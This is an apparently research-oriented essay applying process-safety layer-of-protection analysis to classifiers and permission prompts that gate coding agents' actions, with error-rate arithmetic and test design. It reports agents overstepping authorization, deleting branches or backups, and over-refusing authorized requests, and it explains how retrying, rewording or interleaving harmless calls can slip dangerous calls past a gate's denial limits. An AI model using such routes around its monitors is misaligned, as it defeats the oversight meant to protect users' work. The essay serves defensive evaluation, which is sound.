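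The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, passed in 40.74% of sessions. The most common timing error was interrupting before any sign of danger, which happened in 47% of sessions on average. Very few models interrupted too late. Many models seemed to react to alarming words, and the open-weight ones lost most of their ability when Sun and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones. The strongest models available in late 2026 weren't tested and may do considerably better. Every session in the test contained a danger, so the results don't show how often a model would interrupt a safe session.

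A gate that interrupts prematurely would stop a lot of ordinary work, so it seems best to leave the counting to code and give the model a narrower question. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends tracking how many data sources an agent has touched, how often it reads sensitive data, and what share of its actions need higher privileges. When one of these figures rises sharply, the harness can give the reviewer the total and the user's request, and ask whether the total fits the request. For the old branches, the reviewer would then judge the deletion of all forty as a single action, even if the agent deleted them one at a time.

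## Crediting the protections around the gate

Some wrong deletions will get through even a well-designed gate. The damage then depends on the other protections. A sandbox may contain the command, a person may refuse it, or a backup may restore what it deleted. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) has strict rules about which of these protections a team can count.

### The calculation

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The final report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, explains how to apply LOPA to such an overflow:

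1. **Choose one accident.** For example, petrol overflows from a particular tank and the explosion kills one person.
2. **Set a tolerable frequency from the severity.** In the report's table, a risk of one death is broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in 100,000 a year. For 11 to 50 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million.
3. **Estimate how often the accident starts.** If a worker does a task every week and makes a particular error 1% of the time, the error occurs 0.52 times a year (52 × 0.01).
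4. **Multiply by each independent layer's chance of failure.** This is the probability that the layer doesn't work when it is needed.
5. **Compare.** The analyst repeats the calculation for every way the accident could start, adds up the results and compares the total with the tolerable frequency.

For one starting event, the formula is:

F = I × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

F is the frequency of the accident, I is the frequency of the starting event, and P₁ to Pₙ are the layers' probabilities of failure. (Where AIChE allows conditional modifiers, they multiply the result in the same way.)

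Suppose the weekly error could overfill the tank, and the two layers that protect against this have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01. The accident would happen 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years. This is 52 times the limit for a single death, so the company needs another layer or a better one.

### The same steps for an agent

| Step | Fuel tank | Agent that deletes remote branches |
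|---|---|---|
| Accident | An overflow explodes | Colleagues permanently lose work |
| Tolerable frequency | Depends on the number of deaths | Depends on the loss, which the tool and the target determine |
| Starting frequency | Filling operations × chance of an error | Deletions proposed × chance that one is wrong, which depends on the task context |
| Candidate layers | An alarm with an operator, an automatic shut-off | Sandbox, gate, human approval, backup |

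No regulator sets a tolerable frequency for lost branches, so the team has to choose one. Suppose it accepts one permanent loss every ten years, or 0.1 a year, and its agents propose 2,000 remote deletions a year, of which 1% are wrong. The starting frequency is then 20 wrong deletions a year, and the layers together can let through at most one in 200 of them.

Some useful precautions lower the starting frequency but aren't layers. The fuel storage report doesn't credit written procedures as layers, because a procedure can't detect a hazard or act on it. An instruction to the agent, such as "delete only branches you created", is like a written procedure in this respect. The report also treats operators' checks of their own work as part of their ordinary reliability. An agent that rereads its own command before proposing it may make fewer mistakes, but the team should count that improvement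 in the 1%.

### Three tests for a layer

A protection earns credit only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

To be effective, a protection layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do, and act in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm on a tank is incomplete unless someone or something stops the flow. Similarly, in Claude Code, Anthropic scans web pages, files and tool outputs for injected instructions, and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds any. The warning may well help, but the agent still has to act on it, so the scan alone is not a complete layer.

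A protection can also work against only some accidents. A wall around a fuel tank can keep spilled liquid out of a river, but it doesn't stop a cloud of vapour from forming. Similarly, a backup can restore a deleted branch but can't retrieve published code. Codex's default sandbox blocks network access, so it would stop a remote deletion. But a deletion that the reviewer approves runs outside that restriction, so the sandbox can't be credited as protection against deletions that the reviewer wrongly approves.

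A protection is independent if neither the starting event nor the failure of another credited layer can disable it. For example, Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives no credit to a safeguard that relies on the operator whose error started the accident to correct it. Likewise, if a user names the wrong branch and then approves its deletion, the approval adds no protection, because the user still has the wrong branch in mind.

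*Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) extends this rule to whole work groups, so an analyst may credit each group only once in a scenario. A developer's approval and a teammate's later look at the log would therefore count as one layer of protection at most.

A protection is auditable if the team can test it and has records showing that it still works. Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have a programme for testing equipment, but not for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They insist that human action needs the same validation before it can be credited. A team could test its approvals much as Anthropic did, by occasionally replacing a permission prompt with a dangerous-looking one that runs nothing.

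The audit has to include whatever could disable the protection. For example, data pooled from several companies showed that relief valves, which release excess pressure, failed between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But workers had left a nearby shut-off valve closed, which makes the relief valve useless, between 1% and 4% of the time, even when it was tagged to stay open. The committee writing the industry guidelines therefore set the failure probability for this arrangement at 10% until a site could prove that it did better. A gate is similarly disabled when a session runs with permission checks turned off, or when a broad rule lets commands skip the reviewer.

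### Protections that depend on one rating

Suppose a harness copies the target, sends the call to a classifier and asks a person whenever a call is rated high hazard. If each of these three precautions fails one time in ten, multiplying gives a combined failure probability of 0.001.

Now suppose 5% of the dangerous calls have a low rating by mistake. The harness takes none of the precautions for those calls, so they all get through. The combined failure probability is then about 0.051 (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001), which is 51 times the first estimate. Adding a fourth precaution with the same trigger would hardly lower it.

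The fuel storage report has the same rule for alarms. If an overflow starts because a tank's gauge has failed, an analyst can't credit an alarm that relies on that gauge. When one hazard rating triggers several protections, they all depend on it, so the team should either treat them as one layer or include the rating's errors in the calculation, as above.

The rating may also be wrong more often on the calls that would do harm. An agent that mistakes a colleague's branch for its own may describe it that way, and a reviewer who relies on that description will rate the deletion as minor. The same mistake then leads to the deletion and keeps the gate from stopping it. At least one protection should therefore work regardless of the rating, such as scheduled backups or limits the server enforces on what the agent's account can delete.

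Human approval often depends on a rating too. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user normally isn't asked about calls that the classifier allows. The user therefore can't block harmful calls that the classifier misses before they run, so human approval gets no credit as a protection against them.

### Limits on credit for a plant's control system

Engineers in process plants follow IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls the British version the benchmark standard for the process industries. The standard limits how much protection engineers can credit to a plant's day-to-day control system. Staff may change that system without the strict checks that a dedicated safety system requires.

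The second edition of IEC 61511, released in 2016, allows a risk reduction of at most 10 for a protective function in the control system, which means assuming that it fails at least one time in ten. Derbyshire (2016), in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*, notes that the first edition required a figure below 10. According to a clause Derbyshire quotes, the analyst can credit only one protective function in the control system if that system starts the accident, and two if something else does. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* gives the limit for the two together as 100. These limits apply to control systems that don't meet the standard themselves.

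Ed Marszal, who has served on the US committee for these standards since 1994, explains the rule in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. His example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The control system regulates the flow, sounds an alarm when the tubes get too hot, and can turn the flame down when the flow is low. If the flow stops because the regulating function failed, the analyst can credit the alarm or the flame control, but not both. The flame control would probably get no credit anyway, because it uses the same flow sensor as the function that failed. If a separate pump failed, the analyst could credit both.

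According to Marszal's calculations, two functions can share a central processor and still achieve a combined reduction of 100, provided that their sensors, circuit cards and outputs are separate. They can't reach 1,000, because a fault in the shared processor can disable both. A standby controller doesn't count as independent either. It takes over only when a fault in the main controller is detected, so an undetected fault defeats both controllers.

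In an agent product, the harness and its models together are the closest counterpart to a control system. If the agent proposes a wrong deletion, the accident has started inside that system, so by analogy the team should credit only one protection in it, usually the classifier. The two passes of Claude Code's classifier shouldn't count as two layers, because the same model reviews the same material. A backup model that takes over only when the first one reports an error is like the spare controller.

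The limit of 10 doesn't come from data on agents, so it is only a sensible ceiling for protections that a team hasn't measured, not a default value. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a factor of up to 10 for a person who responds to an alarm, unless the whole function meets the standard for safety systems. The available evidence supports a far smaller factor for people answering an agent's permission prompts.

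### What people catch that the classifier misses

That evidence comes from Anthropic's study of paid testers, who refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic also ran its classifier on the same commands, and the classifier caught 937 (89%). The classifier alone caught 800, and a person alone caught 6. Subtraction gives the other cells:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
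|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People and the classifier missed the same 110 commands. Anthropic doesn't report this number, which is calculated from the published counts. If the misses were independent, people would have approved about 100 of the classifier's 116 misses (116 × 910 / 1,053), the same share as they approved of all the commands.

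The difference of ten affects how much credit the person deserves. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. If the 1,053 results are separate observations, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one command that looked harmless to both the testers and the classifier could account for much of the gap.

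The fuel storage report explains why a second check often helps less than people expect. A checker may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job correctly, and the first worker may take less care knowing that someone else will check. A checker who relies on the first worker to choose the valve may also confirm that it is closed without noticing that it is the wrong one. The report advises analysts to ask why the checker would notice an error that the first worker missed, and to give the second check no credit if there is no good answer.

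A person who sees only a command's text has no obvious advantage over a classifier that sees the same text. They would have one if they knew something the classifier didn't, such as which branches a colleague still needs. The study couldn't measure that advantage because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects.

The study's design could have affected the testers' catch rate in either direction. They had nothing of their own at stake, which may have lowered it. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which may have raised it. A deletion that wrongly matches one extra branch would be much harder to spot. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

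Anthropic's data from real use show a smaller gap in the same direction. In May and June 2026 the company examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of work they did.

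Human review may be more useful when it covers something other than single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but the gap suggests that users read plans more closely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A developer who checks a few such changes a week is probably paying more attention than a tester answering the fiftieth prompt of a session.

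### Twenty wrong deletions a year

The study's counts can now fill in the example of the remote branches. Suppose that agents propose 20 wrong deletions a year, that the classifier and a person each review every deletion, and that either can stop it. Suppose also that the backup has no usable copy one time in ten. The classifier misses 11.0% of wrong deletions and a person misses 86.4%, so if the two are independent, the expected number of permanent losses is:

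20 × 0.110 × 0.864 × 0.1 = 0.19 a year

The joint count avoids the assumption of independence. Both reviewers missed 110 of 1,053 commands, or 10.4%, which gives:

20 × 0.104 × 0.1 = 0.21 a year

This is about one permanent loss every five years, twice the rate the team will accept. The 20 deletions and the backup's failure rate are invented, and mistaken branch deletions may be harder or easier to catch than the commands in the study.

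| Protections | Losses a year |
|---|---|
| Backup only | 2.0 |
| Person and backup | 1.7 |
| Classifier and backup | 0.22 |
| Classifier, person and backup, assuming independence | 0.19 |
| Classifier, person and backup, from the joint count | 0.21 |
| Classifier and backup, but a person can overrule each block | 1.7 |

Assuming that the testers and the classifier miss commands independently makes little difference here because the testers caught so few, but it would matter more with better reviewers. The testers were about 38% as likely to catch a command the classifier had missed as they were to catch commands overall. If people caught 80% of dangerous commands overall and the same ratio held, they would catch about 30% of the classifier's misses. Together, people and the classifier would then let through 7.7% of wrong deletions, compared with 2.2% if their misses were independent.

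The last row of the table describes a harness that sends every blocked call to a person, who makes the final decision. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so this design would stop only 137 of 1,053. Real users would probably be more careful if the prompt showed why the classifier had flagged the command, and they would also see far fewer prompts. But a team should test this before letting people overrule the classifier, since a careless person could remove most of its protection.

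### Credit for layers that share a cause

The largest errors come from crediting a protection with more risk reduction than it provides. Suppose an analyst assigns the person the plant standard's maximum factor of 10 and assumes independence. The estimate becomes 20 × 0.110 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.022 losses a year. That is well within the team's limit, but the joint count gives a figure almost ten times as high.

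Primatech's rule for layers with a common cause of failure is to credit only one of them. The analyst can choose the one most likely to fail, to be cautious, or the one that acts first. Crediting only the person would give 1.7 losses a year, which is far too pessimistic, while crediting only the classifier gives 0.22, very close to the joint count. Bridges and colleagues are stricter and say that LOPA can't be used if the layers aren't independent. They recommend methods that follow each combination of failures, as the joint count does on a small scale.

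A backup can also fail for the same reason that the original was deleted. Suppose the agent's account has access to the backups, and in three out of ten wrong deletions the agent also deletes the backup. If the backup fails one time in ten in the other cases, its overall failure probability is 0.37 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), and expected losses rise from 0.21 to 0.77 a year. A mirror that copies every change within minutes is worse still, because it copies the deletion too. Storing backups under an account that the agent can't use prevents the agent from deleting them.

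Sessions with the gate turned off have a similar effect. Suppose a quarter of the team's sessions run with permission checks off, which is about the share among Claude Code's users, and wrong deletions are spread evenly over all sessions. The classifier would then miss 33% of wrong deletions (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11). With only the classifier and the backup, losses would rise from 0.22 to 0.67 a year. The person couldn't help in those sessions, because turning off the checks also removes the prompts.

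### Improving the backup

The team in the example could meet its limit by testing its backups more often. A backup system can break without anyone noticing until a test or an emergency reveals the fault. Bridges and colleagues calculate the failure probability of such a layer as:

P = λ × T / 2

Here λ is how often the layer breaks and T is the time between tests. A backup system that breaks once every five years and is tested yearly would be broken 10% of the time (0.2 × 1 / 2), as the example assumes. Monthly tests would reduce this to 0.8% and expected losses from 0.21 to about 0.02 a year. Having a person review every deletion only reduces expected losses from 0.22 to 0.21.

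Each test must restore an actual branch, because a message that the backup ran doesn't prove the backup is usable. Testing more often doesn't protect work that colleagues pushed after the last backup. If that is the main reason the copy is missing, the team needs to back up more often instead.

Multiplying by P can overstate the losses when a layer is needed more than about twice between tests. Bridges and colleagues describe a layer that has a failure probability of 0.01, is tested yearly and is needed ten times a year. Multiplication gives 0.1 accidents a year, but the correct figure is 0.02, the rate at which the layer breaks, because the first accident reveals the fault and someone can repair it. The backup in the example is needed about twice a year, so either method gives about 0.2. This correction doesn't apply to the classifier, which can make a new mistake on every call.

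### How precise the results are

Bridges and colleagues warn that the figures in a LOPA calculation are usually uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. They are also likely to be wrong in the same direction, since the same managers and maintenance staff look after all the layers. The difference between 0.19 and 0.21 losses a year is therefore far too small to justify a decision on its own.

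They use nuclear power as a warning against trusting very low calculated risks. Licensing studies put the risk of a core meltdown at about one in a million per reactor per year. By their count, there have been five publicly known meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, more than 500 times the predicted rate. They consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year meaningless, because errors by the people who run and maintain a plant will outweigh everything in the calculation. They trust comparisons between alternatives more. In the branch example, monthly backup tests have a large enough advantage over a second reviewer that they would still be the better choice if the inputs were considerably wrong.

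A team running agents can also check its figures sooner than a chemical plant can. With twenty wrong deletions a year, the team would soon learn whether its starting frequency is right, and it can run thousands of planted commands through the classifier in a test environment.

### When there is no backup

If an agent pushes confidential code to a public repository, no backup can undo the disclosure. If agents attempted 20 such pushes a year, the classifier would let about two through at the miss rate from the study. Anthropic's hard denials don't add a separate layer of protection, because they rely on the same classifier.

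A better second layer would be an access key that works only for named private repositories. The server would then reject a push to any other repository, even if the gate had allowed it. The team would still have to check regularly that the named repositories are private.

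## Setting the threshold and testing the gate

If a gate estimates risk, someone has to set the threshold at which it interrupts the agent, then test how often its decisions are right. A key that works only for named private repositories needs no threshold, because the server rejects pushes to any other repository.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

Interrupting the agent prevents some of a call's expected harm (p × L, the chance that the call is wrong times the loss if it is) but takes time, so the gate should interrupt when:

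s × p × L > C

Here s is the chance that interrupting stops a wrong call, and C is the cost of the interruption. Dividing by s × L gives a threshold for p:

p > C / (s × L)

If the gate blocks the call, s is close to 1. If it asks a person, s is the chance that the person refuses a wrong call. Suppose a wrong call would waste eight hours and a question takes one minute. If the user catches every wrong call, the gate should ask whenever p is above 0.2%. If users catch only 13.6% of wrong calls, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the threshold rises to 1.5%. Frequent questions may also make users less attentive, which adds to C.

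For the request to clean up old branches, the earlier estimates were a 64% chance of error and 40 hours of repairs. Asking even a person as inattentive as the testers would prevent about three and a half hours of expected harm, so the question is easily worth a minute. The deletion of login-test has an expected harm of about five minutes, but the user named the branch and would probably just confirm the deletion, so s is close to zero and the gate should let the call run.

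### Retrying instead of stopping

How much a block delays the user's work depends on what happens next. If the block ends the session, the user may lose an hour before noticing. If the harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, the agent can try something safer within a minute.

| Loss if the call is wrong | Block when p is above, if a block costs a minute | Block when p is above, if a block costs an hour |
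|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | Never worth blocking |
| 8 hours | 0.2% | 12.5% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.002% | 0.1% |

Retries let a gate be much stricter for the same overall loss. No reviewer can reliably estimate a probability as small as 0.002%, so a hard denial makes more sense than a threshold for the largest losses.

Without retries, false positives would end many long sessions. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial. If each of those denials ended the session, Gusto's engineers would have a strong reason to turn the gate off.

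### Limits on repeated denials

A retry also gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous call past the gate. If the gate missed 17% of dangerous calls at random, an agent that tried three times would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance is probably lower for near-identical calls, since the gate tends to repeat its verdict, but rewording the command may raise it.

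Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews.

Random errors would rarely trigger these limits. At a 0.4% false positive rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless calls, on average, to produce twenty needless blocks, and three in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. When an agent reaches a limit, it is probably repeating a forbidden action, or the gate is repeatedly blocking a legitimate one, and a person should review the case either way.

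The total number of denials matters because, as OpenAI explains, any review that doesn't end in a denial resets Codex's count of consecutive denials. An agent could therefore make harmless requests between forbidden ones and never reach three in a row.

Claude Code's return to manual approval is risky because the agent has just been proposing suspicious calls, and a tired user may approve one. Ending the turn, as Codex does, is safer but interrupts more work. A compromise would be to show the user a list of recent denials before any further prompt.

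### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic tested its classifier on three sets of calls. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, used to measure how often the classifier blocked calls needlessly. The second was 52 real overeager actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated, such as pushes to untrusted repositories and web addresses containing passwords.

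| | Needless blocks, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Because the second pass reviews only the calls that the first one flagged, it can't add needless blocks or reduce misses. In these tests it removed about 810 needless blocks per 10,000 calls, but it let through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions and 39 more of the 1,000 leaks.

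The 17% rate comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Estimating the rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 cases. The set also includes only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and those that escaped notice may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

### How many blocks are warranted

The share of warranted blocks depends on how rare dangerous calls are. Suppose 5 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. At a 17% miss rate, the gate blocks an average of 4.15 of them. At a 0.4% false positive rate, it also blocks about 40 of the 9,995 harmless calls. That makes 4.15 of about 44 blocks warranted, or roughly one in eleven.

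| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Dangerous calls stopped | Needless blocks | Share of blocks that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 40 | 9% |
| 50 | 41.5 | 40 | 51% |

Nobody has published the true number of dangerous calls, and it surely varies between teams. The gate can be worthwhile even if most of its blocks are unnecessary. If each block delays work by a minute, 44 blocks save time overall as long as the average dangerous call would waste more than about 11 minutes. If each block delays work by an hour because it stops the session, the average dangerous call would have to waste more than about 11 hours.

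A team can use the same method to decide whether the second pass is worth having. If 5 in every 10,000 calls are dangerous, the second pass prevents 810 needless blocks per 10,000 calls but lets through about 0.5 more dangerous calls. If each needless block wastes a minute, the second pass is worth having unless a dangerous call would do more harm than the loss of about 26 hours. A gate could therefore accept the first pass's verdict for tools with a very high hazard rating and use the second pass for everything else. The team should first measure the first pass on those tools separately, because it probably blocks far more than 8.5% of harmless calls when the command looks destructive.

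False positives also add up when a gate applies many rules to each call. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models that gave a separate probability for each of 23 rules, such as "permanently deletes data". One model, Jev 1.14, wrongly matched a rule 2.5% of the time, but it interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions because one false match was enough to interrupt an action. When Beno added examples and counterexamples to each rule, interruptions fell to 4.8% and the share of hazards detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno works for a company that sells such a gate and used synthetic calls, but the result is still a good reason to count interruptions per action instead of errors per rule.

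The rarity of dangerous calls also explains why companies test with synthetic ones. If 5 in 10,000 calls are dangerous, a team would have to examine 1.2 million real calls to collect 600 dangerous ones.

### OpenAI's figures, and why they aren't comparable

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of user-approved actions that needed to leave the sandbox. On synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The prompt injection figure covers running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say most of the additional misses were not serious, a judgment often made by their own researchers.

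OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's overeager actions were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Synthetic cases may be more blatant than the mistakes agents make in practice. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of Anthropic's own synthetic leaks.

The denial rates for harmless calls can't be soundly compared because their denominators differ. Codex's reviewer denied 0.9% of the calls it saw but only 0.07% of all actions, since most actions stay in the sandbox and never reach it. Anthropic's 0.4% falls between these figures, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 calls would normally skip the classifier. A user's approval also doesn't prove that an action was harmless, so some of the 0.9% may have been correct denials.

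Running two gates through the same test may not show which is better if each protects a different agent. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, against both Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. But with no gate at all, the attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference came from the agents. Codex's reviewer prevented more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, whereas almost none would have succeeded without Claude Code's gate. To compare the gates, a tester would have to give both the same calls.

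### How the choice of test cases changes the result

Error rates rise sharply when the user's request is ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code on tasks with clear goals but unclear limits, and 81.0% of the out-of-bounds actions went through. This was partly because 36.8% of all state-changing actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

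Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks in late 2026 with newer versions of three products:

| Product | Out-of-bounds actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 31% |

None of the three gates blocked out-of-bounds actions significantly more often than permitted ones. These figures are consistent with the companies' own, because most of the out-of-bounds actions broke rules that nobody had told the reviewer. They measure how a gate performs when users don't state the limits, so they matter to teams whose users write short requests.

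Stating the limits too clearly in the prompts can make the test too easy. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt said what the user had authorized, but that removing only that statement raised the rate to 17.1%. A test set should include requests with and without such a statement, in roughly the proportions that real users write them.

The format of tool calls can also affect a gate's error rate. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) rewrote tool calls as shell commands without changing their effects. TS-Guard, a small model trained to review tool calls, then wrongly blocked 29% of harmless actions on one benchmark, up from 7.8%. The error rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. A team whose agent works mainly through a shell should test its gate on shell commands.

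A single test run isn't enough either. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 out-of-bounds actions three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

### Removing a signal

A team can check whether the gate needs both the tool's hazard and the task context by removing one of them and rerunning the same test. A low error rate alone doesn't show whether both are needed.

Anthropic ran a test of this kind when it tried a classifier that did not see the user's messages. This classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for because it could not tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one. No error rates were published, so the number of extra blocks per avoided miss is unknown.

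Removing the user's goal had the opposite effect in *SecureGARD* (2026), a system that blocks any change not grounded in the user's goal or an approved plan. Without that check, successful attacks rose to 1.7%, a larger increase than removing any other part caused, and the agent completed slightly more tasks when nobody was attacking it. The results differ because the two systems use the user's input differently. Anthropic's classifier starts from a list of dangerous actions and uses the user's words mainly as grounds for an exception, so removing them makes it stricter. SecureGARD uses the user's goal as an extra condition, so removing it makes the system more lenient.

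### A fuller test

A fuller test would run three versions of the gate on the same calls: one with only the tool's hazard rating, one with only the task context, and one with both. The cases should come in groups of four, so that neither signal is enough by itself:

| | The user names the branches and the action | The user says "sort out the old branches" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the branches from the remote | Allow | Ask |
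| The agent lists the branches on the remote | Allow | Allow |

A gate that uses only the hazard rating has to treat both deletions alike, so it gets at least one wrong. A gate that uses only the context has to treat both calls under the vague request alike, so it gets at least one of those wrong. Only a gate that uses both can get all four calls right, and the share of groups in which it does so is a useful score. A gate that allows or stops everything scores zero.

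The team should record the calls once and replay them to every version without executing them, as Yang and colleagues did. If the agent ran again each time, it would react to the different verdicts and propose different calls. The team should also compare the versions at the same false positive rate. If one version misses 10% of dangerous calls and stops 5% of harmless ones, while another misses 20% and stops 1%, the first may just be stricter. Adjusting the thresholds until both stop 1% of harmless calls would show which version uses better information.

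A test that hides a signal from the gate also has to hide any other text that reveals it. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger hid the user's request from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of harmful steps it caught on one benchmark fell only from 83% to 76%. The model could still read the agent's explanation of each call, which often reveals what the user wanted. Removing the explanation as well lowered the share by another 4.4 points, but removing it while the request was still visible made no difference.

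Overlap between signals can hide their value in a similar way. *STARS* (2026) describes a system that scores how risky an agent's action is in light of the request. Adding information about the action's history and the origin of its data slightly improved the ranking of risky actions, from 0.216 to 0.231 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Removing any one kind of information made little difference, apparently because the others partly repeated it. A team that only tested removing one kind at a time might conclude that it could drop every kind.

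### Published tests that come close

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same request and the same action, but they differed in one fact, either the user's permissions or who had written a document that the agent read. That fact made the action right in one case and wrong in the other, and a model passed a pair only if it got both cases right. When the models could see neither the permissions nor the authorship, they passed 5.8% of pairs, which could only be luck because the two cases looked identical. When they could see both, they passed 49%.

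Each fact helped most in the cases that depended on it. But where only the document's author mattered, six of the ten models did worse with both facts than with the author alone, by up to 15.6 percentage points. More context can hurt, even when it is accurate. The models were also too cautious, failing to carry out 37% of authorized requests when they had both facts. The models were agents deciding for themselves, so a separate gate might behave differently.

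Wu and colleagues tested a separate reviewer with the command alone, with the request added, and with the whole conversation. With the command alone, the reviewer blocked 52.0% of safe tasks overall, but the rate depended heavily on how the task was run. It blocked every safe task that ran a bare script or a compiled program, 11.5% of those that used a build file, and none that used a chain of scripts behind a build file. The reviewer was judging how familiar the command looked, which the overall rate alone doesn't show.

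None of these tests compares a fixed hazard rating, the task context and the two together on the same calls. Beno's comes closest to measuring the tool side alone, but it doesn't measure how much the user's request would add. A team could test all three versions fairly easily by replaying recorded calls, and the results would answer the main question about this kind of gate more directly than anything published so far.

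Sorting errors by hand can also show which signal misled a reviewer. *StepGuard* (2026) reports such an analysis of 575 errors made by a model trained to check tool calls. Of the 307 needless blocks, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, so the model was probably giving the tool's danger too much weight. The 268 misses had more varied causes, and the most common was failure to detect malicious intent, at 19.8%.

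### Reviewing real sessions on two scales

Test cases can't show what happens once people use the gate for their own work. Anthropic reviewed flagged sessions and found less unrequested harm in auto mode than under manual approval. The review rated the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, each on a scale from 0 to 10. For severity, overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a production database was a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code was a 10.

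The second scale keeps harm the user requested from counting against the gate. The published shares, 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, are for severity 7 or above. Auto mode had the lower share at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Anthropic calculated these percentages only from sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. That selection alone could produce a gap between the two modes. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all six. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions in total but 250 auto mode sessions, serious harm appears in 6% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

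Users also chose their own mode. If they pick manual approval for riskier work, auto mode will look safer than it is. But auto mode sessions may be longer, which would give each more chances to go wrong and make auto mode look worse. The grades came from a model, which may misjudge how explicit a request was, as the classifier does.

A team can avoid most of these problems by grading a random sample of all its sessions, flagged or not, and having people check some of the grades. It can then count the gate's misses (allowed actions with high severity and no clear request) and its needless blocks (blocked actions with low severity and a clear request). If the team can also assign the mode at random for a few weeks, it can compare the two modes without wondering whether the difference comes from who chose each one.
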